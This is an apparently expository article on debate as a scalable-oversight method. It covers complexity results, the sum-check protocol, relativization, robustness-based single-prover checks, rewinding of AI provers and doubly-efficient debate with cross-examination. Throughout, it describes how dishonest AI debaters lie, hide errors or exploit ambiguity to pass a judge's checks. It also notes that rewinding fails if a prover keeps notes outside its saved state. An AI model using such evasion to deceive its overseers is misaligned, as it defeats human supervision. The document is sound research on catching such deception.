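which means that she has a statement *x* that wins against every reply *y*. In a longer debate, the quantifiers keep alternating. In the halving debate, each *x* is a midpoint and each *y* is one of two halves. Irving and colleagues use this notation to show how the power of debate grows with the number of messages:

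| Messages | Alice can win when | Class |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | *H*(*q*) = 1 | P |
| 1 | ∃*x* *H*(*q*, *x*) = 1 | NP |
| 2 | ∃*x* ∀*y* *H*(*q*, *x*, *y*) = 1 | Σ₂P |
| A fixed number *k* | *k* alternating quantifiers, starting with ∃ | ΣₖP |
| Polynomially many | Alternating quantifiers for every message | PSPACE |

One problem at the Σ₂P level is deciding whether a given logical formula has an equivalent formula of at most a certain length. Alice writes down a formula within that length. If it isn't equivalent, Bob gives values for the variables that make one formula true and the other false, and the judge evaluates both. Without Bob, the judge would have to try up to 2ⁿ combinations of values for *n* variables. *Beyond NP* (Fortnow, 2005) recounts how Albert Meyer and Larry Stockmeyer discovered these levels, called the polynomial hierarchy, in 1972 while trying to classify a closely related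 problem.

Nobody has proved that the levels are different. If P = NP, every level with a fixed number of messages equals P. If some fixed number of messages were enough for all of PSPACE, the hierarchy would stop growing at that level. Most theorists expect neither, so debates will probably need more rounds for larger inputs.

The polynomial limit on the debate's length also matters. Chandra and colleagues showed that if their computer has polynomial memory but no time limit, it decides exactly EXP, the class of problems that an ordinary computer can decide in exponential time. EXP contains PSPACE, and theorists believe it is larger. For example, Fortnow reports that deciding who wins checkers on an *N* × *N* board is among the hardest problems in EXP when the rules don't limit the number of moves. With a polynomial limit, the problem would be in PSPACE.

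Many other changes to the rules leave the class at PSPACE, such as replacing Bob's moves with random strings, as in Shamir's interactive proofs, or restricting how much the judge reads. Feigenbaum (1998), in *Games, Complexity Classes, and Approximation Algorithms*, describes debates in which the judge reads only a constant number of bits, however long the debate is. The judge chooses the bits at random, and the debaters encode their moves so that these spot checks are informative. An honest Alice still wins every time, and an honest Bob wins with probability at least 2/3. Drucker later showed that the encoding need not make debates much longer. If a circuit with *s* gates can judge the original debate, the length of the encoded debate in bits exceeds *s* by only logarithmic factors.

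### Hiding messages from the debaters

In all these debates, both sides read everything, but in a refereed game the judge questions each debater in private. Kol and Raz (2014), in *Competing-Provers Protocols for Circuit Evaluation*, credit Uriel Feige and Joe Kilian with showing that refereed games with polynomially many rounds can decide every problem in EXP. Earlier work had shown that they can't decide any problem outside EXP. With one round of private questions and answers, refereed games can decide exactly the problems in PSPACE.

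Secrecy makes a game harder to analyse. In a public debate, the best move depends only on what can happen next, so a program can evaluate one position at a time using little memory. In poker, by contrast, how much to bet on a strong hand depends on how often the player would make the same bet with a weak one, because the opponent can't tell the two situations apart. A program that solves a refereed game has to consider all such positions together. Gutoski explains that the tree of possible plays has exponential size and that a known algorithm solves such games in time polynomial in the size of the tree. Refereed games are therefore in EXP.

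The judge in a refereed game can use secrecy to catch a false answer. Suppose the correct answer is the line 2*t* + 1. If a dishonest debater knows that the judge will test its answer at *t* = 3, it can send the false formula *t* + 4, which also gives 7 there. But if the judge does arithmetic modulo 101 and secretly picks the test point at random, any false line passes with probability at most 1/101, because two different lines meet at most once. Two different polynomials of higher degree also agree at only a few points, provided that the degree is still low.

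The protocol of Kol and Raz, which builds on Feige and Kilian's, encodes a whole computation in such polynomials and asks each debater for some of them. The judge proceeds as follows:

1. Calculate one value directly from the input, and use it to test a polynomial from one debater at a secret point.
2. If the polynomial fails, its sender is lying and loses.
3. If it passes, it is almost certainly correct. Use it to calculate the correct value of a polynomial from the other debater at another secret point, and test that one.
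4. Continue in this way, working from the input of the computation to its output.

The first false polynomial will very likely fail the judge's test, because everything the judge used to test it was correct. The questions sent to each debater reveal nothing about where the judge will test that debater's answers. Both sets of questions together would reveal the test points, which lie where curves sent to one debater cross curves sent to the other. The protocol would therefore be unsafe if the debaters could read each other's messages.

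Kol and Raz also measure how communication depends on the number of rounds. For a circuit of size *s* and depth *d*, where depth is the longest chain of gates from input to output, *r* rounds take about *d*^(1/*r*) bits, multiplied by a power of log *s*. Exponentially large circuits of polynomial depth can compute everything in PSPACE, so one round with polynomially many bits is enough for PSPACE. Circuits for EXP may also be exponentially deep, but polynomially many rounds keep the messages short.

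### Debaters who forget

In *A Game-Theoretic Classification of Interactive Complexity Classes*, Feigenbaum, Koller and Shor (1995) asked what happens if a debater also forgets some of its own earlier questions and answers, which game theorists call imperfect recall. Forgetting helps the judge because it handicaps the debater. An Alice who remembers nothing has to answer each question without knowing what else the judge has asked, so she can't adjust later answers to fit earlier lies. In *Rational Proofs with Multiple Provers*, Chen, McCauley and Singh (2015) say that such provers "essentially act as oracles".

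Her answers then amount to a document that she fixed before the debate and that the judge can open at any page. The document can be exponentially long, because a polynomial-length question can specify any one of exponentially many pages. This leads to NEXP, the version of NP in which witnesses may have exponential length. Questioning separate copies of Alice that can't communicate has a similar effect. If Bob is the forgetful one instead, the class is coNEXP, in which every no answer has such a witness.

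| What the debaters see and remember | Problems that the game can decide |
|---|---|
| All messages are public | PSPACE |
| Private messages, one round | PSPACE |
| Private messages, polynomially many rounds, perfect recall | EXP |
| Only Alice forgets | NEXP |
| Only Bob forgets | coNEXP |
| Both forget | At least EXP with an NP oracle |

In the last row, the exponential-time program may also use an oracle that solves problems in NP. The exact class is unknown, but *Interactive proofs with competing teams of no-signaling provers* (Gutoski, 2010) gives an upper bound in the second level of the exponential hierarchy, the exponential-time counterpart of the polynomial hierarchy. The larger classes require the judge to keep messages secret or control what the debaters remember, and their hardest problems take honest debaters more work, so the table is not a ranking of protocols.

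All these games are zero-sum. In *Non-Cooperative Rational Interactive Proofs*, Chen, McCauley and Singh (2017) object that zero-sum games have to assume that the prover who should win always tells the truth. They pay each prover separately. In their example, the provers are asked whether three colours are enough to colour the points of a network so that no two linked points share a colour. The first prover earns $1 for saying no. If it says yes, it must supply a colouring for the second prover to check, and it earns $2 if the colouring stands or nothing if the second prover exposes an error. The second prover earns $1 for approving the colouring, $2 for correctly naming a link whose ends share a colour, and nothing for a false accusation.

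The second prover does best by judging the colouring correctly, and a first prover who expects this does best by answering truthfully. This requires both provers to care about the payments and be able to work out which answer pays most, but it doesn't assume that either is honest.

### What Bob has to know

In the surviving-falsehood proof, Bob picks a false sub-claim in every round, but the proof doesn't include a method for finding it. In the halving debate, he can find it by running the program up to the midpoint himself. If his snapshot differs from Alice's, the first half of her claim is false; otherwise, the second half is. When the computation has 2¹⁰⁰⁰ steps, this takes 2⁹⁹⁹ steps in the first round alone, and an honest Alice needs just as many to give the correct midpoint snapshot.

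Irving and colleagues give the debaters unlimited computing power so that only the judge's is limited. Their theorem therefore shows how much a weak judge can supervise in principle, but leaves open whether any real debater could play the honest strategy.

Bob has to find the false sub-claim in every round, because one wrong choice loses him the debate. In the prime-counting example, Alice's count for the numbers from 1 to 8 was correct. If Bob had picked that half in the first round, she could have told the truth from then on and won, even though her opening claim was false. If he had picked halves at random, he would have had a one in sixteen chance of reaching the number 9. In a debate of 100 rounds with one false half each time, his chance of success would be about one in 10³⁰.

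Even a small error rate matters in a long debate. If Bob has an independent 99% chance of picking correctly in each round, he gets through 100 rounds without a mistake only 37% of the time. To win more than half of such debates, he needs a chance of about 99.3% per round.

Repetition can make up for occasional mistakes, since a single loss is enough to reject Alice's claim. If Bob catches the lie 37% of the time and his mistakes are independent across debates, he has about a 1% chance of missing it in all of ten debates. Repetition doesn't help if he would have to guess through 100 rounds, or if Alice's argument is obfuscated, meaning that both debaters know it contains a false step but neither can feasibly find it.

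## Deciding whether one prover is enough

Shamir's 1992 theorem, IP = PSPACE, shows that a judge with one prover can decide exactly the problems in PSPACE, the same class that a judge with two debaters can decide. Leaving Bob out would avoid running a second model, and the designer would no longer have to assume that one of two debaters is honest. Whether the designer can leave him out depends mainly on whether the judge knows every rule of the computation or has to ask an oracle some questions.

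If coin tosses replace Bob's choices in the halving debate, the judge catches a false claim about a computation of *T* steps with probability only 1/*T*. Rothblum (2026) calls this version "cut-and-choose" in *Doubly-Efficient Interactive Arguments for Bounded-Space from One-Way Functions*. Random challenges work reliably only if a false claim fails most of them, so Shamir's proof first turns the claim into a statement about polynomials.

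### The sum-check protocol

Take the formula *f*(*x*₁, *x*₂) = *x*₁*x*₂ + *x*₁. On the inputs (0,0), (0,1), (1,0) and (1,1) its values are 0, 0, 1 and 2, which add up to 3. Alice claims they add up to 4. All arithmetic is modulo 17, so we keep only the remainder after division by 17.

1. Alice sends a line that she says equals *f*(*x*, 0) + *f*(*x*, 1). The correct line is 3*x*. The judge adds the line's values at 0 and 1 and compares the total with her claim. The correct line gives 0 + 3 = 3, so she has to send a false one. She sends 2*x* + 1, which gives 1 + 3 = 4.
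2. The judge picks a random number from 0 to 16 and gets 5. Alice's line has the value 11 there, so she must now defend the claim that *f*(5, 0) + *f*(5, 1) = 11. The true sum is 15.
3. Alice sends a line that she says equals *f*(5, *x*). The correct line is 5*x* + 5, but its values at 0 and 1 add up to 15. She sends 3*x* + 4, which gives 4 + 7 = 11.
4. The judge picks another random number and gets 3. Alice's line has the value 13 there. The judge works out *f*(5, 3) from the formula and gets 20, which is 3 modulo 17. Alice loses.

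She could have won by luck. Her first line meets the correct one at *x* = 1, so if the judge had picked 1, she would have had to defend *f*(1, 0) + *f*(1, 1) = 3, which is true, and could have won by answering honestly from then on. Her second line meets the correct one only at *x* = 8. Two different lines meet at most once, so her chance of being this lucky is at most 1/17 in each round, and her overall chance of winning is at most 1/17 + (16/17)(1/17), or about 11.4%.

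For a polynomial *f* in *n* variables, with degree at most *d* in each, a false claim escapes detection with probability at most *nd*/*p* when the arithmetic is done modulo a prime *p*. With 100 variables, degree 3 and a prime near 2⁶¹, that is less than one in 10¹⁵. The judge does a little arithmetic in each round and evaluates *f* once, whereas summing the values directly would take 2¹⁰⁰ evaluations. *Time-Space Trade-Offs for Sumcheck* (Baweja, Chiesa and Fedele, 2026) describes the protocol as a fundamental building block of proof systems.

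To apply the method to logic, we replace "*x* and *y*" with *xy*, "*x* or *y*" with 1 − (1 − *x*)(1 − *y*), and "not *x*" with 1 − *x*. The polynomials agree with the logical expressions when the variables are 0 or 1, but they also have values at other numbers, such as 3 and 5. Summing the polynomial for a formula over all 0/1 inputs counts the inputs that make the formula true. Problems in PSPACE have alternating quantifiers instead of a sum, and Shamir's proof handles these with similar rounds and extra steps to keep the degrees low.

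### Why an oracle breaks the proof

In step 4, the judge needs the value of *f*(5, 3). Suppose that *f* is a lawyer's judgement instead of a formula. The two bits select one of four passages in a contract, and *f* is 1 if the lawyer would approve that passage. There is no passage (5, 3), so the judge has no passage to ask the lawyer about.

We could still define a value there. Exactly one polynomial with degree at most 1 in each variable agrees with the lawyer on all four passages, and modulo 17 its value at (5, 3) is

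8*f*(0,0) + 5*f*(0,1) + 7*f*(1,0) + 15*f*(1,1).

The formula from the example gives 7 + 30 = 37 here, which is 3 modulo 17, as before. But the judge needs all four of the lawyer's answers to calculate this value. If 20 bits select the passage, the judge needs more than a million answers, which is as much work as reading the whole contract. Alice can offer the value herself, but then the judge needs another way to check it.

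A theorem relativises if it remains true when every party is given access to the same oracle, for any choice of oracle. The theorem that debate decides PSPACE relativises, because the halving debate ends with a single step that takes at most one ordinary query, but IP = PSPACE does not relativise. Richard Chang and colleagues proved in 1994 that if the oracle is random, then with probability 1 there is a problem that has no single-prover interactive proof, even though a program with access to the oracle can decide it using polynomial memory. Lance Fortnow proved a related result the same year about written proofs that a judge checks at a few places. He constructed an oracle for which, given any fixed power of *n*, some problems in NP have no such proof if the judge may read only that many bits.

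A second prover helps most when a claim depends on every one of a large number of judgements. Suppose Alice's claim rests on a million human judgements and she has misreported one of them. A judge who checks 1,000 at random finds the false one with probability 0.1%, and would have to check 990,000 to find it with probability 99%. If Alice has an opponent, Bob, he can point to the false judgement, and the judge then has to check only that one.

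The alignment team at the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) therefore offers the heuristic that, to be relevant to AI safety, "an interactive proof result must relativize" (quoted by Chen and colleagues in *How to Avoid Debate*). A judge can ask people questions but can't write their judgement down as a formula, so a proof that needs the formula can't be used to check human judgement.

### No single prover can handle every oracle

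Barbara, Chiesa and Guan (2024) proved in *Relativized Succinct Arguments in the ROM Do Not Exist* that even a single-prover protocol that avoids polynomials cannot work with every oracle. ROM stands for the random oracle model, in which every answer is independent and random. For any reasonable running time *t*, some computation that takes *t* steps with a random oracle has no single-prover protocol in which the judge's number of queries grows more slowly than *t*. This holds even with extra rounds of interaction, and even if the judge's running time and the length of the messages can grow to any fixed power of *t*.

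A simplified version of the argument shows why. A program sends the oracle *t* yes-or-no questions and outputs whether the number of yes answers is odd, so changing any one answer changes the output. Suppose some protocol has completeness 2/3 and soundness 1/3, and the judge makes *q* queries. To defend the wrong output, Alice picks one of the *t* questions at random, pretends it has the opposite answer, and otherwise follows the honest strategy.

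Unless the judge asks that question, the conversation looks the same as an honest one about a different oracle, for which Alice's claim would be true. The judge asks it with probability at most *q*/*t*, so Alice wins with probability at least 2/3 − *q*/*t*. Soundness requires this to be at most 1/3, so *q* must be at least *t*/3. If there are a million possible questions, the judge has to ask at least 333,334 of them.

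Cheating takes Alice barely more work than answering honestly, so limiting her computing power does not fix the protocol. This argument does not apply to debate, because Bob knows which answer she changed.

The theorem doesn't rule out a single-prover protocol for human judgement, because human judgement has many patterns and a random oracle has none. It does mean that any such protocol must rely on some special property of the oracle or the computation, and a designer who uses such a protocol has to give evidence that the property holds.

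### Computations that tolerate wrong answers

Chen and colleagues use two such properties. The more widely applicable one is robustness. A computation is *ε*-robust if changing at most a fraction *ε* of the oracle's answers never changes the output. A false answer may change which questions the program asks later, so we count an answer as changed only if it is wrong for the question actually asked.

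To make the output of a 0.1-robust computation false, Alice must lie in more than a tenth of her answers. A judge who checks 44 answers at random will miss every lie with probability less than 1%. The number of checks needed depends on *ε* but not on the number of questions.

The judge also has to make sure that Alice's answers really lead to her output and that she answered the right questions. When no question depends on an earlier answer, the protocol works as follows:

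1. Alice runs the computation and records every question and answer in a list.
2. Alice and the judge carry out an interactive proof of proximity. In this kind of proof, the judge reads only a few entries of a long list and very probably rejects if the list is far from every list that supports the claim.
3. Alice supplies the entries that the judge wants to read. The judge puts each of those questions to the oracle and compares the answers.
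4. Alice gives an ordinary interactive proof that she worked out those questions correctly from the input. This is possible because no oracle answers are involved.

If Alice's claim is false, the correct list is far from every list that would support the claim, so entries from the correct list very probably fail the test in step 2. False entries fail in step 3 or very probably in step 4.

When questions depend on earlier answers, the proof in step 4 would involve the oracle. Chen and colleagues therefore divide the questions into levels, so that each question depends only on answers from earlier levels. Alice first sends a checksum of each level, a summary that singles out at most one list among those close to the correct one. She then gives one proof of proximity per level, working back towards the input.

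The following table gives the resource requirements, omitting constant and logarithmic factors. The computation has an input of length *n*, makes *ℓ* oracle queries in *d* levels, and runs on a circuit of depth *D*. The error is 2^(−*σ*) in the rows with statistical soundness.

| Setting | Soundness | Judge's time | Judge's queries | Rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust, independent questions | Statistical | *σ*(*εℓD* + 1/*ε* + *n*) | *σ*/*ε* | *D* |
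| Robust, dependent questions | Statistical | *σd*(*εℓD* + 1/*ε* + *n*) | *σd*/*ε* | *dD* |
| Robust, dependent questions | Computational | 1/*ε* + *n* | 1/*ε* | Constant |
| Low-degree oracle | Computational | *n* | 1 | Logarithmic |

In the first two rows, the judge's time includes the term *εℓD*, so a more robust computation can take longer to check. For a million independent questions, depth 20 and *ε* = 0.01, this term is 200,000 steps, and the judge makes about 100 queries. The designer could run the protocol with *ε* = 0.00022, since a computation that tolerates 1% of answers being wrong also tolerates a smaller share. That reduces the term to about 4,500 steps but raises the number of queries to about 4,500. If the oracle is a person, answering the extra queries will take far more time than the saved steps would have.

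#### How realistic is robustness?

Chen and colleagues argue that robustness is a natural requirement for human judgement because people make mistakes, and a conclusion that one mistaken answer could overturn is not worth much. They suggest making a task robust through redundancy, for example by rephrasing each question or asking several people and taking the majority answer.

Redundancy protects against scattered mistakes much better than against a deliberate lie. Suppose a contract is sound only if all of its million passages are, and five people review each passage. Alice can still hide a bad passage by misreporting three of the five million reviews. That is a smaller fraction than the one in a million she would need with a single review per passage, so random checks are no more likely to find the false answers. Chen and colleagues leave it to future work to determine which realistic tasks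 are robust and how redundancy could make them so. Li and colleagues use fractional block sensitivity, a more general form of robustness, for debate itself.

#### Oracles with a formula behind them

The last row of the table needs no robustness, but it requires the oracle to be a low-degree polynomial that the judge can query at any point, including points like (5, 3). Alice commits to two polynomials, one that encodes all her questions and one that encodes all the answers. The judge picks a random point, asks Alice for both values there, and queries the oracle once to check that the answer matches the question. If even one of her answers is false, the two sides of this check are different polynomials, which agree at very few points, so the judge almost always catches the lie, as in the sum-check.

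Chen and colleagues suggest using a database, such as a copy of the web, as the oracle. Any database has a low-degree polynomial that agrees with it on every entry. But as with the four passages, the polynomial's value at a random point generally depends on all the entries. A human rater cannot provide that value, so the judge needs a trusted service that has read the whole database.

### Proofs and arguments

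A protocol has statistical soundness if the bound on a false claim's chance of success holds against provers with unlimited computing power. It has computational soundness if the bound holds only against provers that run in polynomial time. Cryptographers call a statistically sound protocol a proof and a computationally sound one an argument, a sense of the word unrelated to the arguments that debaters make.

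Computational soundness makes protocols more efficient because Alice can commit to a long list by sending a short code. She computes the code with a collision-resistant hash function, which means nobody can feasibly find two lists with the same code. She then uses a protocol by Joe Kilian to prove that the committed list leads to her output, and the judge opens 2/*ε* random entries and checks them with the oracle. If more than a fraction *ε* of the answers are false, the judge misses them all with probability at most (1 − *ε*)^(2/*ε*), which is less than 14%. Repetition reduces this probability further.

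If Alice could find two lists with the same code, she could show the judge whichever entries suited her. Guan, Kalai and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding*, doubt that such hardness assumptions are prudent when the prover is a powerful AI system. They cite recent AI-discovered results against the Exponential Time Hypothesis and an algorithm that, if those results are correct, solves the elliptic-curve discrete logarithm problem in subexponential time. Much of today's cryptography depends on that problem being hard. Kilian's protocol relies on hash functions instead, but powerful AI systems may find weaknesses in those too.

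### Rewinding the prover

Guan and colleagues avoid cryptography by using the fact that whoever runs an AI model can save its state and restore it later. Alice works out a long encoded record of the computation but doesn't send it. Whenever the judge wants to read an entry, the judge restores her to the moment she finished the record and asks for only that entry. This is a practical way to create Feigenbaum and colleagues' forgetful debater, who can't adjust one answer to fit another.

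The protocol still requires a robust computation. The judge reads the circuit description once, and after that its running time is close to *n* + *m* + 1/*ε*, where *m* is the length of the output. The number of queries is proportional to 1/*ε*, and the honest prover's time is roughly proportional to the size of the computation when *ε* is not too small. Soundness is statistical, but only if the judge can fully rewind the prover. The guarantee fails, for example, if the prover is a model that can keep notes in a file outside the saved state.

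One experiment tested the protocol on MNIST, a collection of images of handwritten digits. The oracle was a classifier that guesses the digit from six visible pixels, and the computation took a majority vote over many random choices of pixels. As the number of votes grew from 256 to 67 million, the judge's median number of queries stayed between 74 and 80. At the largest size, the judge took about an eighth as long as direct evaluation, and the prover took about 60 times as long as direct evaluation.

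The number of queries follows from the robustness. At the median *ε* of about 0.31, 77 queries are enough, because (1 − 0.31)⁷⁷ is below 2⁻⁴¹, the chance they allowed of missing every false answer. But they selected images whose votes were already robust, and they acknowledge that the judge could have estimated a plain majority without a prover by sampling about as many votes. The experiment therefore confirms the resources needed but doesn't show that the protocol is useful for a realistic task. The protocol would be useful for computations that process the answers further or choose later questions based on earlier answers.

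### Keeping a single prover's work feasible

Shamir's theorem gives the honest prover unlimited computing power. *Towards a Doubly Efficient IP = PSPACE* (Chen, Hong and colleagues, 2026) puts the prover's time for a computation with memory *S* at 2^(*S* log *S*) or more, up to a constant in the exponent, even if the computation is short. Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum began the study of doubly-efficient single-prover proofs, in which the honest prover runs in time polynomial in the computation's running time *T* and the judge runs in time far below *T*.

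Their protocol works on circuits with a short description. Starting from Alice's claim about the output, it uses the sum-check to reduce a claim about each layer of gates to a claim about the layer below, until only a claim about the input is left. The judge's time is about *n* + *D*, up to powers of log *T*. This saves the judge a lot of time when a circuit has a billion gates in 50 layers. But if a billion steps each depend on the one before, *D* is a billion and the judge saves no time.

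For long computations of that kind, later protocols split the computation into segments and check many together. If only one segment is false, random sampling will probably miss it. Alice therefore has to satisfy extra constraints, such as checksums of the snapshots between segments, designed so that one false segment causes violations in many places. The judge then samples. The table shows the results so far for computations that use polynomial memory, with a judge who runs in time polynomial in *n*. The running times leave out constants in the exponent.

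| Protocol | Longest running time covered |
|---|---|
| Reingold, Rothblum and Rothblum (2016) | *n*^((log *n*)^*δ*), for a small constant *δ* |
| Berger and colleagues (2025) | *n*^√(log *n* / log log *n*) |
| Chen, Hong and colleagues (2026) | *n*^(log *n*) |

The 2025 result is from *Efficiently Batching Unambiguous Interactive Proofs* (Berger, Goyal and colleagues). Computations in PSPACE can take exponential time, so we are not yet close to a doubly-efficient version of IP = PSPACE.

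Debate does much better on this measure. In the halving debate, the judge reads messages of total length about *S* log *T*, and the honest debaters run in time polynomial in *T*. In the best single-prover proofs with statistical soundness, the judge's time grows with 2^√(log *T*), up to a constant in the exponent, and Rothblum writes that none are known in which it grows only with a power of log *T*. His own protocol achieves this slower growth with computational soundness. It assumes only that one-way functions exist, which is a weaker assumption than the collision-resistant hash functions in Kilian's protocol.

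None of these protocols works with an arbitrary oracle. They can show that a particular neural network produced a particular output, because the network is a known circuit, but they can't show that a lawyer would approve of that output.

### Choosing between one prover and two debaters

| The computation | Better choice | Judge's queries |
|---|---|---|
| Known completely, no oracle | One prover | None |
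| Plain majority or average of oracle answers | Random sampling, no prover | Depends on the margin |
| More complex, with known robustness *ε* | One prover, with rewinding if the judge controls the machine | About 1/*ε* |
| Uses a database that a trusted service can evaluate as a polynomial | One prover, if the cryptography is acceptable | 1 |
| One wrong answer can change the output | Debate | 1 for a deterministic oracle |
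| Robustness unknown | Debate | 1 for a deterministic oracle |

Debate's advantage in the last two rows depends on an honest opponent who can find the false answer. If neither debater is honest, a designer may do better with more human checks. A single-prover protocol can also fail without the designer noticing, because if the designer overestimates the robustness, Alice will pass every check even though her claim is false.

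Similar tasks can belong in different rows. Guan and colleagues give the example of a model that reads hundreds of pages of company records and reports which laws the company has broken. If the evidence for a violation is spread over many documents, so that no small group of judgements decides the verdict, one prover may be enough. If the only evidence is a single email, misreporting one judgement changes the verdict, and the judge needs an opponent who will point to that email.

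## Keeping the honest debater's work small

In the halving debate for PSPACE, an honest Bob may have to run a program for 2⁹⁹⁹ steps before his first move. Doubly-efficient debate rules this out. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen and colleagues require the honest debater to finish in time polynomial in the input length *n*, but set no time limit for a dishonest opponent. The judge's time should grow at most linearly in *n* and in *l*, the length of an oracle query, and the number of queries should ideally stay constant.

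A debater with limited time can beat one with unlimited time because a dishonest Alice can move the error in her computation but not remove it. Bob can find the error by running the computation himself, which takes about *T* steps, where *T* is the length of the computation, however long Alice spent hiding the error. He stays within polynomial time as long as *T* is polynomial. He also needs a deterministic oracle, so that he and the judge get the same answer to the same question.

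### Naming the midpoint

Suppose a program adds up the numbers 3, 1, 4, 1, 5, 9, 2 and 6, one per step. The total is 31, but Alice claims it is 32. In each round she states the running total at the middle of the disputed steps, and Bob picks the half he says is false.

| Round | Disputed steps | Total before them | Alice's total after them | Alice's midpoint | Bob picks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
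| 1 | 1–8 | 0 | 32 | 9 after step 4 | Steps 5–8 |
| 2 | 5–8 | 9 | 32 | 24 after step 6 | Steps 5–6 |
| 3 | 5–6 | 9 | 24 | 14 after step 5 | Step 6 |

Only step 6 is left, and Alice has to maintain that 14 + 9 = 24. The judge does the addition, and Bob wins.

This debate applies the rules and proof of the halving debate to a computation that the debaters can run. Bob compares each midpoint with his own running total, so he can keep the disputed claim false until the judge checks it. An honest Alice runs the program once and states only correct midpoints.

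Theorem 5.1 gives the costs for a computation with *T* steps and memory *S*:

- The honest debater's time is proportional to *T* log *T*. Bob runs the program for *T*/2 steps in the first round, *T*/4 in the second and so on, which adds up to fewer than *T* steps. In the example he does seven additions. The factor log *T* covers the work of keeping track of where the program is reading.
- The judge's time is proportional to *S* log *T*, because there are about log *T* snapshots of *S* bits each.
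- The judge makes at most one oracle query, for the last step.

The printed rules in Brown-Cohen and colleagues contain a slip that anyone implementing this protocol should correct. After Bob says which half is false, the rules continue the debate on the other half, but the proof works only if the debate continues on the half Bob calls false. In round 1 of the example, the printed rules would move the debate to steps 1–4, where Alice's total of 9 is correct, and she would win with a false claim. The 2024 conference version still contains the slip.

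The judge saves time only if the snapshots are small. If the program is revising a 300-page contract, each snapshot contains the whole draft. A computation of a million steps takes 20 rounds, so the judge would have to read about 20 drafts.

### Writing out the whole transcript

Alice can instead write out every running total at the start, as she did with the five steps of the contract example, and Bob then names one step that breaks its rule.

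| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number added | 3 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 5 | 9 | 2 | 6 |
| Correct total | 3 | 4 | 8 | 9 | 14 | 23 | 25 | 31 |
| Alice's total | 3 | 4 | 8 | 9 | 14 | 24 | 26 | 32 |

Only step 6 breaks its rule, so Bob names it. The judge reads 14 and 24 from Alice's transcript and 9 from the input, and Bob wins.

To find such a step, Bob runs the program himself and names the first place where his transcript differs from Alice's. If Alice's output is wrong, the transcripts must differ somewhere. The first step where they differ depends only on earlier steps, where they agree, so only its result can be wrong. If the claim is true, an honest Alice writes the correct transcript, and the judge finds no error wherever Bob points.

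Theorem 5.3 turns this into a guarantee with completeness 1 and soundness 0. If the challenged step is a question to the oracle, the judge has to read the question's *l* bits. Bob lists their positions, each of which takes about log *T* bits to write, so the judge's time is proportional to *l* log *T*.

| | Midpoint protocol | Whole-transcript protocol |
|---|---|---|
| Alice writes | About log *T* snapshots of *S* bits | *T* bits |
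| Bob sends | One bit per round | One step and the positions it depends on |
| Honest debater's time | *T* log *T* | *T* log *T* |
| Judge's time | *S* log *T* | *l* log *T* |
| Oracle queries by the judge | At most 1 | At most 1 |
| Judge may skip parts of the debate | No | Yes |

In the contract example, the judge now reads one disputed passage instead of 20 drafts, but Alice has to write a much longer statement.

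The judge's one oracle query is the only human work in the debate. Brown-Cohen and colleagues do not assume that the debaters honestly report their predictions of human answers. A false report is a wrong step in the transcript that Bob can point out. After training, the developers still run the debate but no longer consult a rater. They accept Alice's answer unless Bob points to a flaw.

### Cross-examination

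In an ordinary debate, the judge reads every message, which would take *T* steps if Alice wrote out the whole transcript. The whole-transcript protocol therefore needs a more permissive model, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues call debate with cross-examination. In this model, the judge may read selected parts of the debate, and the debaters and the judge may question separate copies of either debater that cannot communicate with each other.

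Selective reading is enough for Theorem 5.3. If nobody stores Alice's transcript, the judge can question copies of her instead. One copy gives the total after step 5, and another gives it after step 6. Neither knows what the other was asked or which step Bob has challenged, so neither can adjust its answer to protect the false claim. If Alice is a language model, the developers can create such a copy by removing the debate's earlier messages from the model's context.

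The idea comes from experiments at OpenAI in which people debated physics questions in front of judges who did not know the subject. Barnes, Christiano and colleagues report in *Writeup* (2020) that dishonest debaters often escaped by being ambiguous. One debate was about an iceberg that contained an air bubble and floated in a tub of water. The dishonest debater argued that the iceberg displaces more water when the air escapes, so the water spills over.

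The argument depends on what "the iceberg" means. If it means the ice and the air together, an increase in displacement would make the water spill over, but there is no increase. If it means only the ice that remains, its displacement does increase, but this doesn't make the water spill over. The dishonest debater could defend whichever part of the argument the honest one attacked by choosing the meaning that made that part true.

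With cross-examination, the honest debater can ask a copy of the opponent, saved when the original argument was made, which meaning it intended. The copy has to answer without knowing which part the honest debater will attack. The honest debater then attacks the part that this answer makes false. If several copies give different answers, the honest debater can show the contradiction to the judge. Barnes and colleagues found the method promising in several practical examples but thought that some mixture of evasion and inconsistency might still defeat it.

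#### From PSPACE to NEXP

Barnes and colleagues also state that cross-examination raises the power of debate from PSPACE to NEXP, which is also the class for games in which only Alice forgets.

In the halving debate, Alice has to write each midpoint snapshot in full. If a snapshot is exponentially long, she can only describe it, and one vague description may fit many snapshots. If some of these agree with the start of the disputed steps and others with the end, but none with both, Bob can't tell which half to attack.

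Cross-examination solves this as follows:

1. Bob works out how a copy of Alice from the start of the debate would answer questions such as "What is bit 5,000 of the snapshot after step 2⁹⁹?" The copy's answers can't depend on anything that happened later.
2. If the copies usually give the same answer to each question, their answers define every snapshot completely. Bob treats these snapshots as Alice's commitments and halves the computation until one step is left.
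3. The judge needs to see only the few bits involved in that step. If Alice now changes one of them, Bob asks copies from the start of the debate about that bit several times and shows the judge the contradiction.

Copies can answer questions about an exponentially long witness in the same way, and this is how debate reaches NEXP.

This argument assumes that Bob knows how Alice's copies would answer and can find an error in an exponentially long computation. Barnes and colleagues worried that real debaters could not do this. Theorem 5.3 avoids the problem by applying cross-examination to a polynomial-length transcript that an honest Bob can recompute.

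They also suspected that games with cross-examination have no equilibrium, because each debater benefits when its own copies can predict it but its opponent, a copy of the same model, cannot. Theorem 5.3 avoids this problem because the debater on the correct side has a strategy that always wins, and that strategy forms an equilibrium with any reply to it.

### When Alice supplies a witness

So far, the debaters have had a program that computes the answer. Often they have only a program that can check a proposed answer, as with problems in NP. Suppose the question is whether some of the eight numbers add up to 30. Leaving out one of the 1s gives 30, so the other seven numbers are a witness.

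In Theorem 7.1, Alice first states a witness *w*. The debaters then use the whole-transcript protocol to argue about whether the checking program accepts *w*. If the claim is true, an honest Alice states a valid witness and wins. If it is false, the program rejects every witness, so Alice has to defend the false claim that it accepts hers, and Bob wins. For instance, no selection of the eight numbers adds up to 32, because all eight add up to only 31. If Alice offers all eight as her witness, she needs a transcript that ends in 32, such as the one in which Bob found the error at step 6.

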